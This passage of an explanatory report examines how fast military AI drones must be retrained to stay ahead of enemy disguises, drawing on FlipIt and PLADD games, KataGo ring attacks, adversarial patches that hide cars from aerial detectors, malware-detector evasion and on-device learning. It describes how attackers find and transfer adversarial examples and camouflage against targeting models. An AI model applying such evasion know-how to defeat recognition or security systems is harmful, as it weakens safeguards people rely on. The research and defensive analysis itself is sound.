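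Most of the known flaws, however, were in old code. While both versions existed, researchers and attackers found 465 vulnerabilities in the fast releases, and 420 of them (about 90%) also affected the slow version, so they were in code that the frequent releases had not changed. Clark and colleagues had to rely on disclosure dates, but attackers have good reason to keep quiet about the flaws they find, so the true mapping times may be shorter.

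The model's second assumption, which matters even more for the tires, is that an update can remove a weakness the defenders haven't noticed. If a team retrains only after its drones start missing tanks, the enemy can finish mapping the AI without interruption. With weekly updates that each have a 50% chance of working, a fix takes two weeks on average after the drones start missing tanks. The enemy searches for four weeks and then exploits the weakness for two, so the exposure is 33% instead of 6%. Most of the gain from fast updates in the table comes from changing the AI before the enemy has finished studying it.

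The enemy may also succeed early by luck, which the formula leaves out because it gives every search the same length. Soldiers might try an effective disguise on the first day or not for three months. If the search takes four weeks on average and is equally likely to succeed on any given day, weekly updates leave the system exploitable about 28% of the time, again at a carry-over of 0.5. Frequent updates work best against searches that need many steps in sequence.

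Evans and colleagues show the same difference with secret keys. Against an attacker who guesses a whole key at once, changing the key after every guess at most doubles the expected time to success, since the attacker only loses the benefit of ruling out failed guesses. Changing the key can help much more against an attacker who works out a four-byte key one byte at a time, which takes at most 1,024 guesses if the key never changes. Changing it every 50 or 100 guesses hardly helps, because the attacker soon has a better than 90% chance of success, but changing it every four guesses makes success far less likely. Faster changes therefore help little until the time between them is short compared with the time the search takes.

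Updates rarely reach every drone at once. If some drones get each version two weeks late, the enemy can use those two weeks to study that version on other drones. For the late drones, this has the same effect as cutting the mapping time from four weeks to two. Under weekly updates, their exposure is 25%, compared with 6% for drones updated on time. Drones that never receive updates are eventually exploitable all the time. If they make up a fifth of the fleet, average exposure is 25% even if the rest update every week. One advantage of a mixed fleet is that the enemy may need a different counter for each version and may not know which version is overhead.

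**Fixes can reveal weaknesses.** An enemy that captures one drone running the old version and one running the new version can show both the same pictures and compare the results. If only the new version recognizes a tank with tires on it, the enemy has learned how to hide from every drone still running the old one. In the worst case, where each release instantly reveals whatever it fixed, drones two weeks behind would be exploitable about 81% of the time instead of 25%. Getting an update to every drone quickly would then matter more than starting the next one.

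A real model has more than one weakness, and the enemy needs only one. If a model has five independent weaknesses, each exploitable 6% of the time, the enemy can exploit at least one about 28% of the time. Retraining the model against tires does not help if the enemy has already discovered that it also misses tanks under white sheets.

**Faster mapping.** The enemy can use AI too, for instance to test thousands of simulated disguises against a captured model. If that cuts the mapping time from four weeks to one, the exposure with weekly updates rises from 6% to 50%. Sandia Lab News describes an experiment in which researchers from Purdue University and Sandia National Laboratories, a US government weapons laboratory, tested how fast machine learning could break a changing defense. The defense ran on a 1553 network, a type of data link used in military aircraft. The obvious response to such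 an attack is to change the pattern before machine learning can learn it.

Even so, the updating side can end up worse off when both sides speed up equally. Exposure depends on the ratio of mapping time to update cycle, so it stays the same if AI halves both. But the force then issues twice as many releases and loses twice as much time to bad ones.

*The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a mathematical model of cybersecurity with AI on both sides, describes another disadvantage for the defender. It compares how much one more unit of AI investment helps each side. Once both have invested, the attacker's AI strengthens the attack and also reduces the value of the defender's AI. This reduction grows with the defender's investment. A drone force that relies on rapid retraining would face a similar problem if the enemy's AI learned to predict what the next model would miss.

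### Should updates follow a fixed schedule?

So far the enemy has used time only to search, but it can also learn when updates arrive. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013), the best-known mathematical treatment of this problem, describes a game in which two players compete for one resource, such as a password. Either player can take control at any moment by making a move, but neither can see who is in control without moving. Each player's score is the share of time in control minus a penalty for the moves made.

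The best schedule depends on what the attacker can learn. If the attacker gets no information during the game, the defender should move at regular intervals from a random starting time, which beats any schedule of independent random intervals with the same average rate. Regular intervals work badly if the attacker learns when the defender last moved, because the attacker can then work out the schedule, strike just after each move and keep control almost all the time.

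In *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues apply this to companies that make employees change their passwords every 90 days. A thief who knows the date can steal the new password right after the change and use it for nearly three months.

The defender can move so often that attacking is no longer worthwhile. If ten days of access are just worth the effort of stealing a password, resetting it more often than every ten days removes the incentive to steal it. Alternatively, the defender can randomize the intervals so that the time since the last reset gives no clue about when the next will come. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that the attacker's best response is then to ignore what it has learned and attack at regular intervals, or to give up. In their experiments, the defender did better still by waiting a fixed minimum time before each random interval.

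The first way out, giving up the contest, suits passwords better than wars. An army under drone attack can't give up, and a disguise that protects a tank for three days may be well worth the truckload of old tires used to make it.

The warning about fixed schedules also applies only in part. In FlipIt the attacker takes control the instant it moves, whereas an enemy facing a new drone version first has to find its weakness. As long as finding it takes longer than the update cycle, knowing the release date helps the enemy little. Random timing does harm here because it leaves some versions in service too long. In the running example, with a carry-over of 0.5, replacing a strict weekly schedule with fully random intervals that average a week raises exposure from 6% to about 14%.

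Predictable release dates are dangerous when the enemy has a counter in reserve. If the enemy knows that new models arrive on the first of each month, it can save a new disguise for an offensive on the second and have almost a month before the next release. A force could vary the exact day with little disruption while updating just as often.

Other games support the view that fixed schedules are sometimes reasonable. *FlipThem*, by Laszka, Horvath and colleagues (2014), extends the contest to several components, which is closer to a fleet or a network. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) also has several components, but it limits each side's resources and lets the attacker observe everything the defender does. In that game, defending at regular intervals and attacking at random intervals are best responses to each other.

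### Published models of similar races

The published model closest to the exposure formula is PLADD (Probabilistic Learning Attacker, Dynamic Defender). In *Evaluating Moving Target Defense with PLADD*, Jones, Outkin and colleagues (2015) built it at Sandia by adding four features to FlipIt. The additions include attacks that take a random amount of time, an attacker who will probably succeed faster after succeeding once, and the attacker's ability to detect some of the defender's moves.

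Finally, the defender has two kinds of move instead of one. A "take" recovers control but leaves the attacker's knowledge intact, like reinstalling the same drone software after a hack. A "morph" also erases that knowledge, like deploying a new model with a different weakness. In PLADD a morph always works, so carry-over is zero. The game therefore favors frequent change more than the formula above does.

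Even so, Jones and colleagues found that morphing is not always worthwhile. When the defender's aim is to make the attacker quit, the best policy can jump straight from never morphing to morphing as often as possible, so a small error in estimating costs could lead the defender to choose the opposite of the right policy. Vineyard, Parekh and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Learning Theory*, later proposed using PLADD to decide when to retrain machine-learning models, a problem very close to the one a drone force faces.

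Models of real wars tend to describe the results of adaptation rather than individual software releases. In *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks* (2011), insurgents compete with a larger, slower army, and the size of their lead determines how often they kill. The time before the *n*th fatal day is proportional to n^(−b), where *b* is near 0 if the army counters every new tactic at once, so that attacks do not speed up, and 1 if it never does. An analyst can therefore use the dates of attacks alone to estimate who is adapting faster, but not to tell whether software, training or tactics made the difference. *Quantitative patterns in drone wars* (2014) applies the same idea to drone strikes on an opponent without air defenses, and finds a rapid escalation followed by a decline.

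Electronic warfare has a more direct counterpart. *Frequency Point Game Environment for UAVs via Expert Knowledge* (2025) simulates drones that keep changing their radio frequencies while opposing drones learn to find and jam them. During the simulation, the overlap between the two sides' frequencies fell markedly, but the jamming side kept adapting and did not collapse. Changing frequency takes very little effort, and the carry-over is close to zero if the new frequency is outside the jammer's range, so fast updating should work well there. It's less clear that the result extends to camera models, which take much longer to change and may keep their blind spots.

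A defender can be as short of money as of time. *Network Optimization Models for Resource Allocation in Developing Military Countermeasures* presents models for choosing which countermeasures to develop on a limited budget to minimize damage over a given period. For a drone force, that could mean skipping a weekly release and putting the effort into a thermal camera that sees through several disguises at once.

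To use any of these models, a force would first need to estimate its own numbers. *When to Reset Your Keys* (2016) criticizes FlipIt for requiring detailed knowledge of the attacker that a defender can hardly verify in advance, and proposes that the defender learn a good schedule from partial feedback during the contest. Drone units could do this by recording which version flew each mission. If hits on tanks drop three weeks after every release, the mapping time is probably around three weeks, although bad weather or a new jammer could produce the same drop. Engineers can estimate carry-over without waiting for the enemy by testing whether a disguise that fooled the old model also fools the new one.

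## Whether a retrained model loses its old weaknesses

Researchers have run this kind of test many times outside the military. They build an adversarial example, which is an input that fools one model, and show it to a second model. If it fools the second model too, they say it transfers. When the second model is the successor of the first, the share of attacks that transfer estimates how much of the old weakness carries over. The result depends heavily on whether the attacker reuses an old attack or looks for a new one.

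### Why two models fail on the same inputs

A recognition model in effect draws a boundary between the images it labels as tanks and all other images. A disguise works if it moves the image of a tank across that boundary. Two models trained on similar pictures tend to have boundaries close together. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) cites measurements by Tramèr and colleagues, who found that the distance from an image to a model's boundary is usually greater than the distance between that boundary and another model's. A disguise that moves an image slightly past one boundary will therefore often move it past the other as well.

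If the training pictures contain no tanks with tires on them, a model retrained on the same pictures has the same gap, even though it starts from different random weights. But gaps in the data can't fully explain why attacks on the old model still work on the new one. *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) notes that attacks do not always transfer and that the fundamental reasons why they do are not well understood.

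Early experiments compared models with different degrees of similarity. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) reported that attacks transferred well between snapshots of one model taken at neighboring stages of its training, which suggests that brief retraining on a few new images leaves most weaknesses in place. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) included two copies of an image network that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images. It found signs that the attack methods best at fooling the original model transferred less well. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) cites a large study in which attacks aimed at a specific wrong label did not transfer between different network designs. That is little comfort to a drone force, because a disguise works if the model mistakes the tank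 for anything else.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest recent measurement of what plain retraining achieves. It examines Magika, a model that helps Gmail send each attachment to the right malware scanner. Small changes to a file fooled the model they were designed for about 90% of the time, but they fooled a model with the same design, similar training data and a different random start only 35% of the time. That implies a carry-over of about 0.4, low enough for frequent updates to help a great deal in the exposure formula.

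However, an attacker can regain most of the lost success rate by training several models and looking for a change that fools all of them. Nasr and colleagues found that as the number of models grew, the success rate approached that of an attack on the target itself. An enemy that captures drones gets such a collection without having to train it. *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (2024) studies the case where each new version faces attacks built from all the earlier ones, and proposes varying hidden training data so that the versions have less in common. If a force issues weekly versions trained on almost the same images, each drone it loses may make the enemy's next attack easier.

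### Go programs retrained against an attacker

The most thorough test of repeated retraining used the board game Go. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) chose Go for *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* because it should be an easy case for the defender. Go programs play far better than people, and an attacker can only make legal moves.

They started from an attack on KataGo, then the strongest open-source Go program, described in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). The attacking program lets KataGo build a ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. The attacker otherwise loses even to amateurs, and a person can easily stop the attack by capturing the stones inside the ring first. One of the researchers learned to play the attack without a computer's help and beat several superhuman programs with it.

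In December 2022, KataGo's developer changed its training so that a small share of games, at first 0.08%, started from positions based on the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers against later versions of KataGo. They also retrained KataGo more intensively themselves, as described below. In the table, "visits" measure how much KataGo searches ahead before each move. It needs only about 64 visits to play at a superhuman level.

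| Version under attack | Attack | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defense | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Adapted ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Second adapted ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Second adapted ring attack, unchanged | 4,096 | 3% |
| May 2024 | "Gift" attack, unchanged | 512 | 0% |
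| May 2024 | Third adapted ring attack | 4,096 | 75% |
| After nine rounds of retraining | Final ring attack | 4,096 | 59% |

In the gift attack, which was a new kind of trick, KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then couldn't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. In February 2024 the developer added positions from this attack and from the second adapted ring attack to the training games, and by May both had almost stopped working. But a newly trained attacker found another variant, with a larger, oblong ring, that won 75% of games, and still won 56% when KataGo searched 16 times as much.

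Tseng and colleagues trained their own program over nine rounds of defense and attack. In each round, they first retrained the defender, which played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. When the defender's results stopped improving, they froze it and trained the attacker against it.

In each retraining, the defender, with 256 visits, soon won more than 95% of its games against the latest attacker, and it kept beating the earlier ones too. But an attacker trained after the ninth retraining, which the defender had never trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and still won 42% at 65,536.

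The retraining made attacks harder to find. Tseng and colleagues trained two more attackers against the final defender without letting them practice on the intermediate versions. The new attackers won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits but only 4% and 5% at 4,096 visits.

All the attackers in the nine rounds used rings, but the rings differed in size, position and, above all, the stones inside them. One round's attacker built a very large group inside the ring, while the last round's built a small diamond. These differences are subtle to a human player, and anyone who can beat one variant can almost certainly beat them all. The retrained program did not generalize in this way.

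Carry-over therefore differs greatly depending on whether it is measured for one attack or for the general weakness. It was close to zero for a particular attack that the developer had trained against, whose win rate fell from 65% to 3%. It was 1 for the weakness to rings in general, because Tseng and colleagues found a ring attack that worked against every version they tested. *Position* (2025) describes the same pattern across research on adversarial attacks, where defenses respond to specific attacks and usually offer little resistance to other kinds. A drone model retrained on tires might similarly recognize every tank with tires and still miss one covered in logs or old mattresses.

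### Car detectors and printed patterns

Go programs receive a perfect view of the board, whereas distance, shadows and rain can degrade a drone camera's images. The closest physical experiments to the drone problem use printed patterns that hide cars from an overhead camera. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020) reported no known earlier attacks designed to camouflage objects in aerial images. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) demonstrated such attacks on real cars and found that they were a realistic threat, although their effect depended on light, weather and distance.

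Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, tested whether retraining helps. They started with a detector trained on aerial pictures of cars. They also had a pattern designed to fool that detector when placed on a car's roof. They then retrained the detector in several ways on 780 other images, taken by a camera above a side street. The numbers below are the detector's average confidence that a real car is a car. The usual threshold for reporting a car is 0.5.

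| Training | No pattern | Old pattern | New pattern designed for this version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 0.83 | 0.14 | Same as the old pattern |
| Retrained on local images | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| The same, plus random patches on the cars | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Ordinary retraining made the detector better at finding plain cars, but the old pattern still hid most of its targets. A drone team that adds fresh footage without examples of the pattern is in the same situation. A new pattern designed for the retrained detector worked as well as the old one had against the original.

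For the third row, Wang and colleagues put patches of random colored noise on the cars in the training images. This resembles training on a known kind of trick, though not on the exact pattern. This training raised the old pattern's result just above the threshold, but a new pattern still worked well.

ARMOR, the method Wang and colleagues propose, adds a training step that blacks out everything outside the boxes marking the cars, which forces the detector to learn from the car itself. They then mix the full images back in, because a detector trained only on blacked-out scenes raises many false alarms on real ones. The resulting detector found cars fairly well even under a pattern designed to defeat it, though the strongest attack they tried lowered its confidence to 0.48, just under the threshold.

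These results come from patterns inserted digitally into test images. Wang and colleagues also printed the old pattern and fixed it to car roofs, with similar results. The original detector's confidence was 0.01, the ordinarily retrained version's was 0.38 and ARMOR's was 0.75. They did not print the new patterns, so the evidence for ARMOR's advantage against those comes only from digital tests.

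Digital tests can be misleading. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) compared patterns on a car's roof with patterns on the ground around it. The ground patterns were the most effective in digital tests, cutting the detector's score by 86%, but the roof pattern worked better once printed and photographed from above. A team that tests its updates only against digital patterns could spend its time defending against one that would hardly work outdoors.

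The result also varies with the scene. When Wang and colleagues repeated the digital experiment with a moving drone above a parking lot, ordinary retraining raised confidence under the old pattern from 0.04 to 0.55. A force can't assume that carry-over measured with one camera applies to another.

On clear images of plain cars, ARMOR's confidence was slightly lower than ordinary retraining's, at 0.92 against 0.96. With motion blur, the gap was much larger, at 0.65 against 0.95. That would be a serious drawback on an attack drone, whose view blurs as it dives. But when the blurred car also carried the printed pattern, ARMOR's confidence was higher, at 0.59 against 0.23.

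Older methods can reduce accuracy more. The best known is adversarial training, which repeatedly computes the most harmful change to each training image and teaches the model to resist it. Wang and colleagues cite one such defense for object detectors that reduced accuracy on ordinary images by 36%. They also tried adversarial training on their own small set of images, but it was unstable and gave poor results both with and without patterns. Drone teams often have just as little labeled footage of a new disguise.

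### Changes that reach the cause

Adding pictures of tires to the training data fixes the model's weakness to one disguise. Engineers have to change what the model relies on to remove the cause of that weakness, for instance so that it recognizes a tank by its overall shape and tracks even when something covers the turret. They can try to do this with more varied training, a different network design or a second type of sensor.

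ARMOR is the best example here of more varied training, since it raised confidence under newly designed patterns from 0.14 to 0.62. In games, the equivalent is to train against many different opponents instead of one, which Tseng and colleagues suggested as a possible remedy for KataGo. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of this idea in a different two-player setting. Programs trained with such methods were generally harder to exploit than one trained alone, but a new attacker that practiced against each frozen program eventually learned to beat all of them more than half the time.

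KataGo used a convolutional network, which analyzes the board by combining information from small neighboring areas. This seemed a plausible reason for it to struggle with large rings, so Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The original attack won only 2.5% of games against the new program at 512 visits. After further training against it, an adapted ring attack won 78%, even at 65,536 visits.

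The 2.5% may not be due to the new design, because the program had also learned from entirely new games. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) better separated the effects of design and training data by training a convolutional network and a mixed network, which alternated convolutional and transformer parts, on the same million human games. On 24 recorded games played by the original attacker, the mixed design cut the attack's chance of success from 70% to 24%. They did not train a new attacker against the mixed network, and the pure transformer's results suggest that one might do much better.

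Car detectors show a similar effect. Wang and colleagues tested the old pattern, designed for a large detector, on a much smaller one with a newer design. After ordinary retraining, the pattern lowered the small detector's confidence only from 0.66 to 0.55, whereas it had lowered the large one's from 0.96 to 0.36. But the small detector was also much less confident about cars without the pattern. A force that switches designs purely to confuse the enemy may lose some of the accuracy it needs for other missions.

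Nasr and colleagues likewise found that attacks transferred less well to a model with a different design than to a retrained copy of the original model. An attacker who trained models with several designs regained some of the lost effectiveness.

**A second type of sensor.** The experiments above each use a single source of information, so they don't measure what a second sensor would add. In principle, adding a thermal camera can help more than changing the model that processes the ordinary camera's images, because the enemy then has to hide a tank's heat as well as its appearance.

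The benefit depends on how the software combines the sensors. Suppose a disguise hides a tank from the ordinary camera 80% of the time and from the thermal camera 50% of the time, independently. If a detection by either camera is enough, the tank escapes only 40% of the time. But the same rule makes decoys more effective. If an inflatable tank with a heater inside fools the two cameras at those same rates, at least one will be fooled 90% of the time. If both cameras must agree, the decoy succeeds only 40% of the time, but the real tank escapes 90% of the time. Assuming independence is also optimistic, since a thick insulating cover can hide both the shape and the heat.

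Training on the exact attack the enemy already has and building a new model from scratch with a different design reduced that attack's success the most. In Go, neither was enough against an attack made for the new version. ARMOR's method of changing what the detector learns from did best against that kind of attack, although the evidence is one digital experiment with cars.

### When a patch is still worth making

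A patch that stops only one trick can still be worthwhile, because the enemy then has to find another. Nasr and colleagues argue that the practical aim is to make attacks harder until the model is no longer the weakest part of the system. With their final defense for Gmail, which went beyond plain retraining, even a well-resourced attacker had to change 50 bytes of a file to succeed 20% of the time. Before, changing 13 bytes worked 90% of the time. Google deployed the defense without waiting for a complete solution.

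Over the nine rounds of the Go experiments, Tseng and colleagues used 18 times as much computing to train attackers (5,114 GPU-days) as to retrain the defender (282). A GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day. If an enemy also needed 18 times as much effort to find each new trick as the defender needed to fix it, patching would favor the defender.

The enemy can, however, build on earlier attacks. Training the original ring attack took 2,223 GPU-days. The variant that beat the May 2024 version took only 293 more, because it began from an earlier successful attacker. The gift attack, which began from a much less developed attacker, took about 1,700. A patch that leaves the underlying cause in place may therefore shorten the enemy's next search, as the PLADD game assumes.

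The computing power needed to find an attack is also a poor guide to how hard it is to develop a disguise in war. The Go attackers could play as many practice games as they liked against a frozen copy of the defender. Soldiers who haven't captured a working drone have to test each disguise under real attack, which is slow and dangerous. But they don't need a perfect pattern, and they can swap tires for a tarpaulin in an afternoon.

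The defender can also look for the next trick itself by testing tarpaulins, logs and mattresses on its own vehicles before the enemy tries them. Tseng and colleagues did this in each round. It shifts the resource-intensive part of the contest to the defender.

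## Systems that learn on the device after they are fielded

In every fix described so far, people noticed a weakness, retrained the model elsewhere and sent out a new version. A drone that corrected its own model in flight would skip nearly all of those steps, which could shorten the update cycle from weeks to seconds. But retraining relies on labels, and the new images a drone's camera collects over a battlefield have none. Methods for on-device learning differ mainly in what they use in place of labels.

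### How a system can change itself

**Thresholds.** The simplest method changes one number. A detector could raise its confidence threshold whenever it marks more than, say, ten objects a minute, on the assumption that most of them are false alarms. That would probably be right over a scrapyard, but if the detector were looking at a column of thirty tanks, it would start to discard real targets.

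**Normalization statistics.** Each layer of a neural network turns an image into many numerical features, such as the strength of edges in one direction. Many networks rescale each feature *x* before passing it on:

x̄ = (x − μ) / σ

Here μ is the feature's mean and σ its standard deviation, both measured on the training pictures. Fog lowers contrast and shifts both values, so later layers receive inputs unlike those they were trained on. The device can recompute μ and σ from its latest images without labels and without changing any trained weights. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested this on photographs degraded by noise, blur and simulated weather. Recomputing them raised a standard network's accuracy from 18.0% to 31.5%.

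**Test-time adaptation** is the general name for adjusting a model with the unlabeled data it meets in use. Besides recomputing statistics, it can change trained weights. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, introduced the best-known way to do this, which makes the model more confident. Their measure of uncertainty is the entropy of a prediction:

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

The sum runs over all classes *c*, and p(c) is the probability that the model gives to each. If the model is certain, H is 0. If it is torn equally between two classes, H is about 0.69, using natural logarithms. Learning then takes four steps:

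1. The model labels a batch of images, 64 at a time in the largest experiment.
2. It recomputes μ and σ from that batch.
3. It calculates which small changes to its weights would lower the average entropy, and makes them. It changes only a scale γ and a shift β for each feature, in x′ = γx̄ + β. These make up less than 1% of the model's parameters.
4. It uses the new values on the next batch.

The method relies on confident predictions being correct more often than uncertain ones. On degraded photographs, it cut the error rate to 44.0%, compared with 49.9% from recomputing the statistics alone.

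Test-time adaptation may help a drone see through fog, but it would be a poor defense against the tires because it can make the model more confident in a mistake. Suppose the model gives a disguised tank a 70% probability of being clutter and a 30% probability of being a tank. The entropy is 0.61. Moving to 90% and 10% lowers it to 0.33, so the method pushes the model further toward the wrong answer unless other images in the batch pull the shared weights the other way.

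**A memory of examples** leaves the network unchanged. In a simple version, the device stores the average features of each class and gives a new image the label of the nearest average. An operator who labels one tank with tires on it can add an entry at once, without overwriting anything. But the network still computes the features, and if it produces nearly the same ones for the tank and a scrap heap, no stored example can separate them.

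**Continual training with a penalty** allows many weights to change but protects the ones that matter for old skills. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed the standard version, elastic weight consolidation. After learning task A, the model learns task B by minimizing

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ*_A,i)²

L_B is the error on the new task, θ_i is the current value of weight *i*, and θ*_A,i is its value after the old task. F_i estimates how strongly the old task depends on that weight, and λ sets how important the old task is relative to the new one. The penalty pulls each weight toward its old value like a spring, which is stiffer for weights that matter more to the old task. Moving a weight with an F of 10 away from its old value adds ten times as much to the penalty as moving one with an F of 1 the same distance.

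The device no longer needs the old training images, but it must store each weight's old value and a measure of its importance, which roughly triples the model's memory use. The penalty also does not provide labels for the new task.

**Sharing** can spread what one system learns to the rest. Drones can send recorded images to a server where engineers train a common model, but that is offline retraining with automatic data collection. In federated learning, each drone trains its own copy of the model and sends only the weight changes to a server, which combines them and sends the result back. Drones can also copy memory entries to each other if their networks still compute the same features. All of these methods need a working communications link, and they spread bad lessons as easily as good ones, which an adversary can exploit.

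### A worked case: robots that store their own successes

*Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI*, published in September 2026, describes CFAM, a learning system designed for defense and other dangerous work. The company Skylark Labs developed it with researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley. CFAM combines networks that stay frozen after training with a memory that grows in the field. Each memory entry records a movement, such as a grasp or part of a flight path, and the situation in which it worked. To reuse an entry, the robot shifts and rotates the stored movement to fit the new scene.

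The robot tries to create a new entry when the frozen network's confidence falls below a threshold and the situation lies close to the edge of the range that an existing entry covers. It carries out the adapted movement while its sensors check each phase, for instance whether the gripper closed or the aircraft kept to its path. If every phase succeeds, the robot stores the movement as a new entry. This process doesn't require an operator to label anything or change the network's trained weights.

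These rules limit the robot to skills it already has. It can't store a new entry for a situation outside the range of every existing one, so a robot that can pick up boxes might learn to pick up heavier ones but not to open doors. The memory has a fixed size, unused entries fade, and the system merges near-duplicates. Still, each new entry extends the range a little, so a long series of them could take a robot well beyond the situations its engineers tested.

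The developers tried CFAM on a robot arm, a robot dog, a humanoid, a quadrotor drone and an off-road vehicle. They gave it one demonstration of each task, then exposed it to changes in viewpoint, lighting, object position and similar conditions while it stored new entries.

| Success rate | Before field learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Individual skills, such as grasping | 74.0% | 87.9% |
| Ten missions, each a chain of skills | 70.3% | 80.5% |
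| Whole tasks, average of five robots | 65.8% | 68.0% |

The developers emphasize the gain of 13.9 points on individual skills, but success on whole tasks, which each consist of two to four skills, rose by only 2.2 points. If failures were independent, the improvement per skill should have raised whole-task success by at least 22 points. The developers warn that the three rows use different units and can't be combined this way, but they don't explain why the gains differ so much.

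On the drone, whole-task success rose from 71.5% to 73.9%. With three rounds of 30 trials each, that amounts to about two more successful flights out of 90, and the developers give no confidence interval.

The missions also don't show how much of CFAM's advantage came from learning in the field, because the developers did not run each robot through the same changes with storage switched off. CFAM's results rose as conditions became harder, while those of an ordinary robot model without the memory fell from 52.8% to 16.4%. Part of that difference may come from CFAM's ability to adapt the original demonstrations, which it had before any field learning.

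They also don't say how much of this happened on the device. They don't report which computers the robots carried, how long it took to store an entry, or how often a robot stored a failure as a success. They also don't report whether the 7-billion-parameter vision-language model that planned the tasks ran on board the drone and the robot dog or on a computer elsewhere. They describe on-device storage as a property of the design and leave measurements in field deployments to future work. They tested only in simulation whether old skills survive, and they report no sharing between robots.

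As tested, CFAM would not help with the tires because it stored new movements in the field, not new knowledge of what objects look like. A camera also can't check whether it succeeded the way a gripper can by sensing whether it is holding a box.

### Learning to counter unfamiliar signals

Electronic warfare systems often get feedback that a camera does not. A jammer can detect whether the radar it transmits against loses its track or changes its signal, and so measure whether the attempt worked without a person labeling the result.

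Most aircraft instead carry files of known radar signals with a prepared response to each. Crews have to record an unfamiliar signal and send it for analysis on the ground. EurAsian Times' *U.S. Tests World’s 1st AI-Powered Radiation Warning Receiver* reports that a countermeasure can take days or even months.

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, has tried to shorten this since 2010, when it began Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare (BLADE). Military & Aerospace Electronics' *AI and machine learning take center stage in electronic warfare* describes BLADE as an attempt to use machine learning against radios and networks that adapt to jamming. A related program, Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC), did the same for radars. According to DARPA, an ARC system was meant to pick out an unknown radar from the other signals around it, assess the threat it posed, then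 create and transmit a countermeasure. Paul Tilghman, a DARPA program manager, told AFCEA, a military electronics association, that this should all happen in real time.

Louis Trebaol, who managed ARC at the contractor BAE Systems, said in Mönch's *DARPA’s Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC) project* that it had countered advanced threats in a closed-loop laboratory test, where the jammer's output affects what it receives next. Defense One's *EW defense moves closer to reality* (2016) reported a further $13.3 million for BAE and predicted that reliable jamming of this kind would "soon be standard".

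Ten years later, no public source appears to confirm that any fielded system devises a countermeasure to an unfamiliar signal and stores it for reuse, though such a system could exist in secret. In a 2022 announcement, DARPA was still seeking processors that would let radios sense new signals as they appear. RAND's *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* describes learning and reprogramming in flight as a goal for the US Air Force, with the existing ground-based reprogramming organization expected to keep important roles.

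Raytheon's Cognitive Algorithm Deployment System (CADS), an AI processor for the receivers that warn pilots of radar, is closer to service. It flew on an F-16 in December 2024, and Defense and Munitions reported that procurement should begin in early 2025. EurAsian Times lists actively countering radar signals as a later aim. Breaking Defense (2025) called CADS a major step toward "cognitive" electronic warfare, the usual name for systems that sense, decide and learn. But Raytheon describes a device that runs algorithms to rank threats quickly, which a trained model can do without changing during a flight.

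Experts also use "learning" in different senses. Karen Haigh, who wrote a textbook on the subject, lists self-learning among the traits of a cognitive system in her June 2026 slides, along with pursuing goals and changing the environment (Haigh, 2026). At a conference reported in Shephard Media's *Fast decisions from cognitive electronic warfare technology may be crucial*, she objected to people who would never let AI make decisions in the field, arguing that they already accept the Kalman filter, which she counts as machine learning.

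A Kalman filter estimates quantities such as an aircraft's position and speed by combining predictions with noisy measurements. It constantly revises its estimates, but the rules it uses to revise them normally stay the same. If revising estimates counted as learning, much ordinary navigation software would be a learning system. An enemy looking for a lasting weakness cares more about whether the rules change than whether the estimates do.

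### Which "learning" drones learn in the field

A practical test of whether a system learns on the device is to give it the same input before and after a mission. If the response is the same, the system has not learned, however well it performed during the mission. Most of the drones that news reports describe as learning from the war would fail this test, because they are retrained offline.

Engineers elsewhere make all the improvements to Ukraine's Avengers models, Zvook's listening stations and the US Navy's mine-hunting drones. If Russia calibrates its drones using residents' photographs of the damage, engineers make the adjustments between attacks. A radio that hops to a free frequency follows a rule somebody wrote beforehand.

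Guidance software that follows a selected vehicle is a borderline case. Some trackers update their stored picture of the target as the drone approaches and the vehicle appears larger. This is a small form of on-device learning, but it applies to only one vehicle and lasts only until the flight ends.

One-way drones gain little from more ambitious on-device learning. A drone that flies for fifteen minutes and explodes can share what it has learned only by transmitting it before it explodes, often through jamming. Reconnaissance drones, ground-based jammers and underwater vehicles that return from their missions could benefit more.

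### Failures that need no enemy

A system that learns from its own output can get worse even without an enemy to mislead it. If it mistakes a tank for clutter and trains on that answer, it becomes more likely to repeat the mistake and train on it again.

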